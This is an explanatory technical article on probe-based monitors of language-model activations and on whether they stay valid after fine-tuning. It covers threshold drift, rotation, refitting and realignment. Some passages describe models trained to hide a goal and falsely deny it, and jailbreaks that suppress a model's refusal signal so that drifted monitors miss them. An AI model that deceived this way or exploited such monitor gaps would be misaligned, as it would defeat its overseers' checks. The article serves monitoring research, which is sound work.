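# Whether a probe refit after fine-tuning still tracks the same property

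## Probes, fine-tuning and what "the same property" means

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a language model's internal activations, such as whether a request is harmful or whether the model's answer is deceptive. Running a probe takes little extra compute because the model already computes its activations when it answers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes experiments that informed the probes Google runs on user-facing versions of Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. A monitor is a probe in use, together with the score above which it raises an alarm.

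Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on new data, shifts its activations. A common remedy is to refit the probe on the fine-tuned model. The new probe may score as well as the old one or better, but that doesn't show that it still detects the same property. "The same property" also needs a careful definition.

### Activations and the linear probe

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it holds a list of numbers for every token, called the activation at that position. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its output to what the earlier layers produced, and this running sum is called the residual stream. A probe usually reads the residual stream after one chosen layer. Each token's activation has 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B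 and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, two of the open models that *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) probed for harmfulness. Where in the prompt a probe reads matters a good deal, because the activation at a token can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones.

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

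score = w·h + b

Suppose an activation had three numbers instead of thousands, and the probe had weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and bias b = −1. A harmful request produces h = (1.5, 0.5, 1.0), and its score is 3.0 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 2.0. A harmless one produces h = (0.2, 0.9, 0.6) and scores 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.3 − 1 = −1.2. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b from labelled examples so that harmful requests score high and harmless ones low. The usual method, logistic regression, also turns the score into an estimated probability that the request is harmful, here 0.88 for the first request and 0.23 for the second.

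The score depends only on the part of h that lies along w. Adding (1, 2, 0) to the first activation leaves the score at 2.0 because the effects of the two nonzero components cancel. Adding the shorter vector (−1, 0, 0) reduces the score to zero. The size of a change in a model's activations therefore doesn't determine how much a probe's output changes.

### Thresholds and AUROC

A monitor needs a threshold to act on scores. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful requests that score at or above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the same share for harmless requests. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often called AUC) measures ranking and doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

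If a probe gives three harmful requests scores of 2.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and three harmless ones 0.4, −0.3 and −1.2, eight of the nine harmful–harmless pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.89. A threshold of 0.5 flags two of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. If an update to the model then adds 0.9 to every score, the order and the AUROC stay the same, but the same threshold flags all three harmful requests and two of the harmless ones.

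In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for a deception probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

### What fine-tuning is, and why activations move

A language model first learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. Fine-tuning is the training that follows. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues. Preference-based methods train it to favour the better of two candidate answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, and training adjusts it towards those that get higher ratings from people, another model or an automatic check. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the computing resources needed for any of these methods by keeping the original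 weights fixed and training only a small add-on to some of the weight matrices. A checkpoint is a saved state of the weights, before or after any of this training.

A model's weights compute its activations, h, from the input, so fine-tuning the weights changes h for the same sentence, even if nobody meant to change the property that the probe reads. The size of the change varies widely. Tsatsos compared base models with their successors by measuring the cosine between their activations on the same prompts, where 1 means an identical direction. The cosine was 0.9998 or above for checkpoints trained only with reinforcement learning, and 0.79 to 0.96 for models trained by distillation, which here means fine-tuning on reasoning traces written by a stronger model.

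### Four choices after an update

Someone who has a probe for the old checkpoint and must now monitor the new one has four options.

| Choice | What happens to the probe | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it frozen | Old w, b and threshold, applied to the new activations | Nothing |
| Reset the threshold | Old w and b, new threshold | Harmless prompts scored on the new model |
| Realign it | Old w and b, applied after mapping the new activations back towards the old ones | Unlabelled prompts run through both models |
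| Refit it | New w, b and threshold | Labelled examples run through the new model |

Keeping the probe frozen takes no extra work, but it can fail badly. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) saw one false-positive rate rise from 1.01% to 15.12% while AUROC hardly changed. Resetting the threshold fixes this kind of failure, where the scores have shifted but kept their order, but it can't fix a probe that now ranks harmless requests above harmful ones.

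Refitting requires the most resources and is the only option that learns w from scratch. The new direction depends on the labels and the new activations, with no constraint to stay near the old direction. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that retrained probes recovered most of the performance that frozen probes had lost, and interpreted this as a sign that the monitored signal usually survives fine-tuning but moves. That may well be right, but the refit result alone supports only the narrower claim that the labels can still be predicted from the new activations. Duan's successful realignments are better evidence that the signal survives, because a realigned probe keeps its old weights.

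### Two instruments, three kinds of agreement

The old probe on the old model and the refit probe on the new model are like two measuring instruments that each turn the same text into a number. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, uses the example of two thermometers whose calibration is learned from data. Both can pass the usual accuracy tests yet disagree by an amount that depends on the temperature, which gives reason to doubt that either measures temperature properly. Žliobaitė produced such a case by training two linear models to infer air temperature from partly different sets of sensors. The models had comparable errors, calibration and tolerance of noise, but the gap between their readings varied systematically with the true temperature.

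Žliobaitė defines measurement stability as the requirement that different runs of a learning procedure, applied to the same observations, give equivalent readings when the measured quantity hasn't changed. This definition suits probes because it compares readings rather than internal workings, and the old and new probe weights apply to different sets of activations. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) applies a related concept from psychology, measurement invariance, to language models. It warns that a prompt designed to measure uncertainty in one model may measure refusal policy in another.

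For two probes, "the same property" can mean at least three things.

The weakest sense is agreement on labels, meaning that both probes classify some test set correctly. A high AUROC after refitting establishes this. But the target, the property the probe is meant to detect, usually occurs in the data alongside other properties, its correlates. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) makes this point about truth probes. It argues that any usable test set consists of settled, checkable facts, and on such a set "true" coincides with "true and easily verified online" and with "accepted by the scientific community". In Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier experiments, truth probes that scored over 80% on common facts fell to 40–60% once the data included negated sentences.

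Input-by-input agreement is a stricter standard. It requires the probes to give matching scores on each text, including a conflict set of texts where the target property and a correlate would call for opposite scores. Probes that meet this standard can still both be wrong. Tsatsos's probes, fitted on base models, flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sound harmful. If a refit probe flagged the same prompts, the two probes would agree, but both would be measuring something other than harm.

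The third meaning, sameness of causal role, concerns how the model uses the information. The philosopher Harding proposed in 2023 that activations represent a property only if the system uses the information they carry about it to perform its task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls this condition the "use criterion". One can test it by altering the activations along a direction and observing how the output changes. Two probes track the same property in this sense if the same alteration, made along each probe's direction in its own model, changes behaviour in the same way.

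Fine-tuning can change whether a model uses a property without changing a probe's scores. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared base models with their fine-tuned versions on the truth of statements, some of them negated. Probes could read the truth almost perfectly in every model. Several of the base models did not use it in their answers, and fine-tuning fixed this. For those models, truth probes fitted before and after fine-tuning would agree on nearly every statement, even though the answers depended on what the probes read only after fine-tuning.

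Input-by-input agreement between the original and refit probes is probably enough for filtering incoming requests, but a claim about what the model knows or intends also requires causal agreement.

### A harmfulness probe that comes to read refusal

Suppose a developer fits a probe on an early checkpoint to separate harmful from harmless requests, and the probe does track harmfulness. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. The developer refits the probe with the same labels and tests it on 1,000 requests, half of them harmful. The fine-tuned model refuses 490 of the harmful requests and mistakenly refuses 10 of the harmless ones, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

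Suppose the refit probe tracks whether the model is about to refuse. It classifies 980 of 1,000 requests correctly, with a true-positive rate of 98% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The old probe, which tracked harmfulness with a little noise, could easily have had the same scores against the labels. But the new probe misclassifies exactly the 20 requests where harmfulness and refusal differ, and in a test of 1,000 those mistakes are easy to dismiss as ordinary error.

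A probe trained to detect harmfulness could quite plausibly track refusal instead. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues examined chat models' activations at two positions. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, regardless of how the model responded. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's judgment of whether a request was harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction generally did not. Duan's probes, including one for harmfulness, read the final token of the chat-formatted prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found the clustering by refusal. This does not show that Duan's harmfulness probe tracked refusal, but its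 AUROC on harm labels could not rule that out.

The relation between the two directions can also vary. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between them in the reasoning model GPT-OSS, which is close to a right angle. The fine-tuning method *HARC* (2026) deliberately couples them to make models safer. Fine-tuning can therefore change how easily a refit probe picks up one direction instead of the other.

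The difference between harmfulness and refusal matters most for jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal strong. A monitor that reads harmfulness could still catch these, but one that had drifted to refusal would tend to miss them, even though they are much of the reason for having a monitor.

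### Text properties and model-state properties

In this example, harmfulness is a text property: a person could label the request without knowing which model will read it. Kramár and colleagues' probes detect another such property, whether a prompt is cyber-offensive. Fine-tuning the model does not change these labels, so old labelled data remains valid for refitting the probe.

"About to refuse" is a model-state property. It describes a particular model at a particular moment, so the same request may put one checkpoint in that state but not the next. Refusal is easy to observe, but deception is much harder to label because calling a statement a lie requires a claim about what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label. One of their reasons is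 that a prompt meant to make a model lie may instead change what it believes, so that the false statement is sincere.

Fine-tuning can create the same ambiguity. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tests probes on models trained to have a hidden goal and to deny it. When the user was on an enterprise tier, the probes separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997 and caught 94% of them at a 2% false-positive rate. With a free-tier user, the AUROC was 0.75 and they caught 2%. The paper argues, partly from cross-checks with another tool for reading activations, that the model did not necessarily believe it had the goal in the free-tier setting, despite its training. If it didn't, its denial was not a lie, and the low scores reflect a wrong label rather than a failure of the probes. AUROC rose to 0.93 when the context included an example of the hidden behaviour. This is consistent with the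 paper's explanation, but the added text also changed the probe's input.

An old probe and a refit probe can disagree about whether the model believes what it is saying and both be right, because the old probe read a different model, the one before fine-tuning. But if they disagree about whether a text describes a crime, which depends only on the text, at least one of them is wrong.

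## How fine-tuning changes the old probe's scores

The first step after an update is to run the frozen probe on the new model. A developer who kept the old test prompts can pass them through both models and compare the scores prompt by prompt. For a text property such as harmfulness, the developer can reuse the old labels. The comparison shows what kind of change a refit would have to handle, and sometimes shows that a new threshold is enough without a refit.

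### Four kinds of change

A shift adds the same amount to every score. A change of spread stretches the scores apart or squeezes them together. A rotation turns the class direction, which runs from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, so the old weights no longer line up with it as before. A loss removes the information from the activations, so no linear probe can separate the classes. Real fine-tuning updates can combine several of these changes.

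| Change | AUROC of the frozen probe | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | Constant if both classes shift equally | Mean of the benign scores |
| Spread | Constant if every score stretches by the same factor | Standard deviation of the benign scores |
| Rotation | May fall | Angle between the class directions, and AUROC of a refit probe, which stays high |
| Loss | Falls | AUROC of a refit probe, which falls too |

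Plotting each prompt's new score against its old one helps show how the scores changed. After a pure shift, the points lie on a line of slope 1 that does not pass through the origin. After a uniform stretch, they lie on a line with a different slope. Rotation and loss usually scatter the points around a line, because the new scores depend partly on features of the prompt that had no effect on the old ones.

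### How a threshold can fail while AUROC stays constant

Suppose the old model's benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its harmful scores follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of benign prompts. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new benign mean, and about 15% of benign prompts exceed it. AUROC stays at 0.92 because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their ranking.

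The table works through this case and some others, always with the threshold at 2.33.

| What the update does | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 37% | 0.92 |
| Adds 1.3 to every score | 15% | 83% | 0.92 |
| Subtracts 1.3 from every score | 0.01% | 5% | 0.92 |
| Doubles every score | 12% | 80% | 0.92 |
| Adds random noise, raising both standard deviations to 1.5 | 6% | 41% | 0.83 |

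Only the added noise changes the ranking, so only in that case would a new threshold fail to restore the old performance. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) makes the same comparison on artificial scores. Shifting the scores left AUROC unchanged but cut accuracy at the fixed threshold from 73.5% to 55.0%. Weakening the signal relative to the noise lowered AUROC by up to 0.13. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17–37% of that lost to a weaker signal. Varshney recommends regressing new scores on old ones before deciding on a repair, which is the numerical version of the plot described above. Because the scores were artificial, the experiment doesn't show how often each failure happens in practice.

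### False alarms after real updates

Shire and Kim measured this on 16 updates between publicly available checkpoints. They tested two of the updates on two datasets, for a total of 18 test cells. For each cell, they trained a harmfulness probe on 4,000 prompts using the old model, set the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and then swapped in the new model. Because a 1% threshold depends on the few highest benign scores, they redrew the benign prompts used to set it, repeated this 1,000 times, and averaged the results.

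The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine cells, most of which covered an update from a base model to its instruction-tuned version. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, was between Mistral-7B v0.1 and its instruction-tuned version. The true-positive rate also rose, from 39.6% to 79.1%, while AUROC fell slightly, from 0.917 to 0.911. These figures are close to those in the second row of the table above.

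The other nine cells mostly covered updates to models that were already instruction-tuned. The false-positive rate at least doubled in two of them and fell by more than half in one, the update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2. That update is arguably the most worrying of the 18 cases, because the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5% and there were fewer false alarms to alert anyone. AUROC fell from 0.978 to 0.973.

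Shire and Kim's comparison can't show whether instruction tuning disturbs thresholds more than later updates do, because the input format also differed between the two groups of models. They fed the first group raw text and gave the instruction-tuned models in the second group their chat format.

AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in each of the 18 cells. Duan's benchmark counts a probe as stale if its AUROC falls by 0.05 or ends below 0.70, and none of the 18 met either condition. General measures of similarity between the two models' activations were also a poor guide to changes in the probe's false-positive rate. On one such measure, where 1 means identical up to rotation and scale, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B scored at least 0.993 at every layer tested, yet the false-positive rate roughly tripled.

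Shire and Kim then asked whether shift and spread were enough to explain the change. They took the old benign scores, gave them the mean and standard deviation observed on the new model, and recalculated the false-positive rate:

adjusted score = new mean + (old score − old mean) × (new standard deviation / old standard deviation)

In the second group, they committed to their predictions before scoring any of the 63 combinations of update and layer. The change recalculated from both shift and spread was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one in 90.5% of combinations, compared with 73.0% using the shift alone. Many of the 63 had barely moved, which makes them easy to get right. Among the 22 that had moved, the figures were 77% and 41%, so spread clearly matters. The recalculation uses the new model's scores, so it explains the change after the fact rather than forecasting it.

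Shire and Kim compared two kinds of fine-tuning data by training LoRA adapters on Mistral-7B v0.1 with either Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, or PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with Alpaca and 21 times with the safety data. Averaged over layers, both adapters did more damage at 25 steps than at 100 or 400. Each adapter came from a single training run, so the exact ratios could easily change on a repeat.

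Shifts in the activations may explain why the safety data did more harm. At layer 12, the average benign activation moved 51 units after 25 steps of safety training and 29 units after 25 steps of Alpaca training, with each coordinate measured in its own standard deviations. Both movements were nearly at right angles to the probe's direction, with cosines of 0.041 and −0.001. Multiplying length by cosine, the movement along the probe was still roughly 2.1 units for the safety data, compared with −0.04 for Alpaca. Shire and Kim interpret this as safety training pushing benign prompts towards the probe's harmful side. That seems plausible, and it matters because safety fine-tuning is when a developer would most want a harmfulness monitor to keep working.

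### Resetting the threshold

Choosing a new threshold corrects for a shift or uniform stretch in the scores, so the probe's weights can stay the same. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through each new model and set the threshold to flag 1% of them. In all nine cells of the first group, this brought the average false-positive rate on other benign prompts to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the 1% target.

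The reset doesn't always restore the old true-positive rate. In the Mistral case above, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the reset. Between the two, it caught 79.1% because the threshold had become too low and flagged too many prompts. In most other cells, the true-positive rate stayed near its old level or improved.

The same stored prompts can show whether a reset is necessary. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer in the first group, Shire and Kim counted how many stored benign prompts crossed the old threshold on the new model. This count flagged 94% of the combinations where the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly did not flag 89% of the rest. A check based on AUROC flagged 2% of the combinations where the rate had changed that much.

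The stored prompts have to resemble the traffic that the monitor will run on. From Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's false-positive rate rose by a factor of 1.17 on ordinary benign prompts and 2.18 on the safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless but contain alarming words. A developer who checked only the ordinary prompts would have missed the larger increase.

### Telling rotation from loss

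Fine-tuning can lower an old probe's AUROC more than it did in Shire and Kim's experiments. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) froze probes and then fine-tuned the models to refuse harmful requests. Standard probes clearly deteriorated, whereas quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision, caused no comparable drop. Shire and Kim put the deterioration at 5.1 to 9.7 points of AUROC, averaged over layers, for models trained on 256 or 512 examples. Their own adapters lowered the probe's AUROC by less than one point at the median, and they could not say whether the model, the data or the amount of training explains the difference.

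When a frozen probe's AUROC falls after fine-tuning, refitting the probe with labelled data can help the developer tell whether the direction that separates the classes has rotated or the activations have lost information. The developer fits a new probe on the fine-tuned model, using the same prompts and labels as before, and compares its AUROC with the old probe's AUROC on the old model. If the two are close, the new activations still separate the classes, but along a different direction from the old probe's weights. If the new probe also does worse, the activations at that layer have lost some of the information that a linear probe can read. Both probes must be trained on the same number of labels, because a probe trained on more labels usually makes fewer errors.

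So far, there is little sign that refit probes perform worse after ordinary post-training. Shire and Kim's refits changed AUROC by a median of 0.002. In Tsatsos's experiments, probes trained on the fine-tuned models did better than probes trained on their base models in all eight comparisons, by 0.003 to 0.052. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that truth probes for two sizes of OLMo-3 had lower error on every post-trained checkpoint than on the base model, at every number of labels tried. These results agree with Duan's interpretation of retrained probes.

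In all of these cases, though, the refit probe may now track a correlate of the original property. A fall in its AUROC is therefore better evidence that the property was lost than a steady AUROC is that it was preserved.

### How far the class direction turns

Tsatsos measured both rotation and its effect on a frozen probe. For each of four base models, he trained a probe on XSTest's 450 prompts and applied it unchanged to two successors, one distilled from a stronger reasoning model and one instruction-tuned. To test each probe fairly, he held out whole types of prompt, along with the unsafe prompts that used the same alarming words. He also calculated the class direction, which he calls the safety direction, in each model.

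Distillation turned this direction by 30.5 to 35.1 degrees, and instruction tuning by 17.1 to 33.6 degrees. The frozen probe's AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a second set of prompts not used in training. Some of these figures have an uncertainty of around 0.04, so a small loss is possible, but it would be much smaller than a 35-degree turn might suggest.

It's worth working out what one should expect. Imagine the harmful and harmless activations as two equally sized, round, normally distributed clouds. Let d be the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations. A probe that points straight from one centre to the other has

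AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the probe instead points at an angle θ to the line between the centres, it picks up only d cos θ of the distance. The spread is the same in every direction because the clouds are round, so the probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation. With d = 2, AUROC is 0.92. A rotation of 30 degrees reduces the separation to 1.73 and AUROC to 0.89. So even under this simple prediction, a rotation that sounds large costs only 0.03.

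On the distilled models, the frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that each model's own probe achieved, somewhat more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the cosine. On the instruction-tuned models, some results were above the prediction and others below it. With only four model families and wide margins of error, the distilled-model results are at most weak evidence that frozen probes do better than the cosine predicts.

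The angle can grow without a matching fall in the AUROC, partly because a probe's score depends only on the part of the activation along its weights. Suppose a probe has weights (1, 0) and the difference between the class averages goes from (2, 0) to (2, 1). The class direction has turned by 27 degrees, but the gap between the average scores is still 2. A refit probe could also use the difference in the second coordinate and would do better than the frozen one. This would fit Tsatsos's finding that the successors' own probes had the highest AUROCs.

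Tsatsos also tested whether the safety direction turned more than other directions do. He built 38 control directions in the same way, using labels unrelated to safety. For 35 of them, he split the eight groups of XSTest prompts into two sets of four, in every possible way, and labeled each prompt by its set. The other three labels used surface features: whether the prompt starts with "How", whether any later word has a capital letter, and whether the prompt is longer than the median.

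In three of the four distilled models, the safety direction turned further than any of the 35 group splits, and in the fourth it turned less than all of them, but the margins were only about 0.01 in cosine. The direction for prompt length turned further than the safety direction in every family. A 35-degree turn therefore seems typical of most directions in these models, and is not by itself evidence that distillation changed how the model represents harm.

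Sampling error is another reason to be careful with angles. A class direction is an estimate from a limited number of prompts, and two estimates from the same model will not match exactly. Varshney gives a formula for how close they should be. Let n be the number of prompts per class, D the number of coordinates in an activation and ρ the distance between the class averages divided by the standard deviation of a single coordinate. If one splits the prompts into halves and estimates the direction from each, then

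expected cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4D/(nρ²))

The noise in the estimate grows with the number of coordinates and shrinks with the number of prompts. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with D = 1,536 and n = 256, Varshney measured ρ as 61 at the layer with the best separation. With sampling noise alone, the expected cosine there is 0.994, so finding that value between an old and a new model would not be evidence of rotation. The rotations Tsatsos measured under distillation are much larger than sampling noise can explain. Their cosines were 0.82 to 0.86, and correcting for the noise changed them by at most 0.03.

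Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, applied simulated perturbations to the embeddings that a safety classifier takes as input. A change of about one degree cut AUROC from 85% to 50%, while the classifier's average confidence fell by only 14%. A much smaller angle than Tsatsos's can do more damage here because it measures how far each embedding moved, whereas his measures how far the difference between two averages turned. Activations often have a large component in common, so harmful and harmless prompts may be only a few degrees apart as seen from the origin, and a small movement can carry one past the other. Because the perturbations were simulated, results on actual updates are a better guide to what fine-tuning does.

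Tracking the harmful prompts alone has a related problem. *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) describes a concept by the average direction of its examples, their angular spread around that direction and the range of their lengths, and follows all three across checkpoints. Its fitted regions contained about 94% of new examples of the concept, but for visual concepts they contained almost as many examples without it. Such a region can rotate without affecting a probe, because a probe depends on the difference between examples with and without the property.

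A monitor can fail even when the probe's AUROC is steady and the rotation is well understood. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 38% to 68% of benign but alarming prompts on the distilled models, up from 29% to 42% on the base models. Shire and Kim found the same threshold problem.

### Why the angle between two probes' weights misleads

A probe's weights depend on the noise in the activations as well as on the difference between the classes. A low cosine between the old and refit probes' weight vectors therefore does not by itself show that the new probe detects a different property.

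When both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, the best linear probe has weights

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class averages and Σ is the covariance within each class, meaning how the coordinates vary among prompts of the same class. The inverse gives less weight to noisy coordinates. Logistic regression approaches the same direction when it has plenty of data.

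Suppose activations have two coordinates, and the averages for harmful and harmless prompts differ by (1, 1). If the noise variances are (1, 1), the probe's weights are (1, 1). If fine-tuning only raises the second variance to 9, the refit probe's weights are (1, 1/9). The weights have turned by about 39 degrees, even though the difference between the averages has not changed.

The old probe has an AUROC of 0.84 on the old model and 0.67 on the new one, where the refit probe reaches 0.77. Refitting is worthwhile here, even though the angle between the probes came entirely from the noise.

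The opposite error is also possible. If the class difference and the variances both change to (1, 9), the class direction turns by 39 degrees, but the best weights are still (1, 1).

Neuroscientists face the same issue when they train classifiers on brain recordings. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* notes that a classifier can give weight to sources with no relevant signal because this cancels correlated noise. The usual correction is to multiply the weights by the covariance of the data. In the example, multiplying (1, 1/9) by the variances (1, 9) recovers the original class difference, (1, 1). With language models, one can often skip this step and compare the class averages directly, as Tsatsos did.

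Tsatsos compared each base model with its distilled successor and found a cosine similarity of 0.82 to 0.86 for the class directions but only 0.67 to 0.77 for the probe weights. Some of this gap may come from the fitting, because two regularised probes can differ even when the underlying directions agree. He did not measure how much two probes trained on the same model would differ, so he treats the weight cosines as lower bounds on agreement.

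The angle between the two weight vectors also depends on the units of the activations. Standardising each model's activations separately puts the vectors in different coordinates, so one has to convert them before calculating the angle. With raw activations, a few coordinates with very large values can dominate the result. For one model family, Tsatsos's raw cosines between class directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts he left out. He relied instead on cosines calculated after dividing both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations.

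In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case. They fine-tuned a vision model to recognise individual gorillas in photographs and fitted probes for the animals' sex before and after. The cosine between the two probes' weights fell from about 0.95 in the first layer to 0.25 in the last. The probes still separated males from females about equally well when each was used on the model it was fitted to.

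Nolting and colleagues recognised that they could not tell from the cosine between the two probes whether the representation had changed in a way that mattered, so they applied each probe to the other model's activations. This transfer worked well through most of the network, including layers where the cosine had already dropped, but deteriorated near the output. A refit probe still worked there, so the information was still present but the old probe could no longer detect it well. For probes of the animals' age, transfer in the middle layers also worked better in one direction than in the other, which the cosine could not have shown because it is the same in both directions.

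## Realigning the old probe before fitting a new one

A frozen probe can fail even though the information is still there, as happens near the output of the gorilla model. Refitting the probe is one remedy, but what it detects then depends on the new labels. Realignment instead keeps the old probe and corrects its input. The developer uses unlabeled texts to fit a map that turns each of the new model's activations into an estimate of the old model's activation for the same text. The old probe then scores that estimate.

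### Fitting the map

The developer chooses a set of texts, separate from the prompts that will later test the probe, and runs each one through both models. At the layer and token position that the probe reads, text i gives an old activation hᵢ and a new activation hᵢ′. Let m and m′ be the averages of the two sets. The developer then looks for a matrix A that brings each hᵢ′ − m′ close to hᵢ − m. From then on, every new input gets the score

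score = w·(A(h′ − m′) + m) + b

where w and b are the old probe's weights and constant. Multiplying this out gives

score = (Aᵀw)·h′ + [b + w·m − (Aᵀw)·m′]

A realigned probe is a linear probe on the new model, with weights Aᵀw, so it can't separate the classes better than the best linear probe on the new activations. The corrected constant matters for the threshold, because using the new weights with the old constant would generally shift every score. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) makes the same correction when it transfers the last layer of one classifier to another network, and it always transfers the weights and the constant together.

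The choice of A determines which changes realignment can undo. An orthogonal map, also called a Procrustes map, can only rotate or reflect the activations. It minimises

Σ ‖A(hᵢ′ − m′) − (hᵢ − m)‖², subject to AᵀA = I

The solution uses the matrix M = Σ(hᵢ − m)(hᵢ′ − m′)ᵀ. Its singular value decomposition is M = USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and the diagonal matrix S does the stretching. Dropping S gives A = UVᵀ.

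Suppose the old probe has weights (1, 0) and no constant. The old model gives a harmful request the activation (2, 1) and a harmless one (−2, 1), so the probe scores them 2 and −2. Fine-tuning then rotates every activation by 90 degrees and adds 5 to the first coordinate, producing (4, 2) and (4, −2). The frozen probe now scores both requests 4. The orthogonal map undoes the shift and the rotation, and the scores return to 2 and −2. The realigned probe has weights (0, 1) on the new activations.

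An orthogonal map preserves distances, so it can't undo a stretch. If fine-tuning triples the second coordinate and leaves the first alone, a probe with weights (1, 1) behaves as though they were (1, 3), and some requests may change places in the ranking. A ridge-regression map can correct this because it allows any matrix, with a penalty on large entries. It minimises

Σ ‖A(hᵢ′ − m′) − (hᵢ − m)‖² + λ‖A‖²

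and the solution is A = M(C + λI)⁻¹, where C = Σ(hᵢ′ − m′)(hᵢ′ − m′)ᵀ.

| Change caused by fine-tuning | Orthogonal map | Ridge map |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of all activations | Undoes it | Undoes it |
| Rotation or reflection | Undoes it | Undoes it, with some shrinkage |
| Stretch in some directions only | Can't undo it | Undoes it if the texts vary enough in those directions |
| Loss of information | Can't undo it | Can't undo it |

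The ridge map is flexible, but fitting it means estimating every entry of A, about 16.8 million for activations with 4,096 coordinates. A sample of 1,000 texts leaves roughly three quarters of the directions undetermined, and the ridge map sets those to zero. The penalty also pulls the estimates towards their average, which tends to narrow the spread of scores and can make the old threshold unsuitable. In Shire and Kim's tests, the false-positive rate was off its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with ridge maps and in 13 with orthogonal maps.

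Shire and Kim also tried to corrupt the maps by including high-scoring harmful prompts as up to 1% of the alignment texts. This changed the realigned probe's false-positive rate by a factor of two or more in only 5 of 162 tests. A threshold reset was much more vulnerable, since 1% of such prompts left the monitor catching at most 1.7% of harmful requests.

### Random maps and shuffled pairs

A realigned probe may score well for reasons that have nothing to do with matching the two models, so a developer needs controls.

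A random-map control replaces the fitted matrix with a random rotation. The old probe should then do about as well as guessing. If it still performs well, the test is too easy or the classes differ in almost every direction.

A shuffled-pair control uses the same fitting procedure but pairs each new activation with the old activation of a different text. This removes only the correspondence between texts, so the averages m and m′ stay the same. If the probe still recovers, the apparent repair didn't depend on that correspondence and has some other cause, such as overlap between the alignment texts and the test prompts.

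Shuffling has to completely break the link between activations and their documents. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) describes a similar control that scored probes against activations from the wrong document. Shifting the activations by one row gave a result above chance, because neighbouring rows often came from the same document. Shifting them by half the dataset brought the result down to chance.

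Both controls rule out trivial successes, but they don't show that the map has carried over the target property rather than a correlate, because a correlate also varies with the text.

### Duan's benchmark

Duan ran the largest test of frozen and realigned probes so far, on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes covered four monitoring tasks, each with up to 1,000 prompts, at six layers. For each task and layer, Duan trained five probes on different subsamples. Duan then applied them to twelve updated versions of Qwen and nine of Gemma, because three kinds of quantised checkpoint weren't available for Gemma. This gave 2,520 combinations of model version, task, layer and probe.

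| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Fell by at least 0.05 | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on type | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
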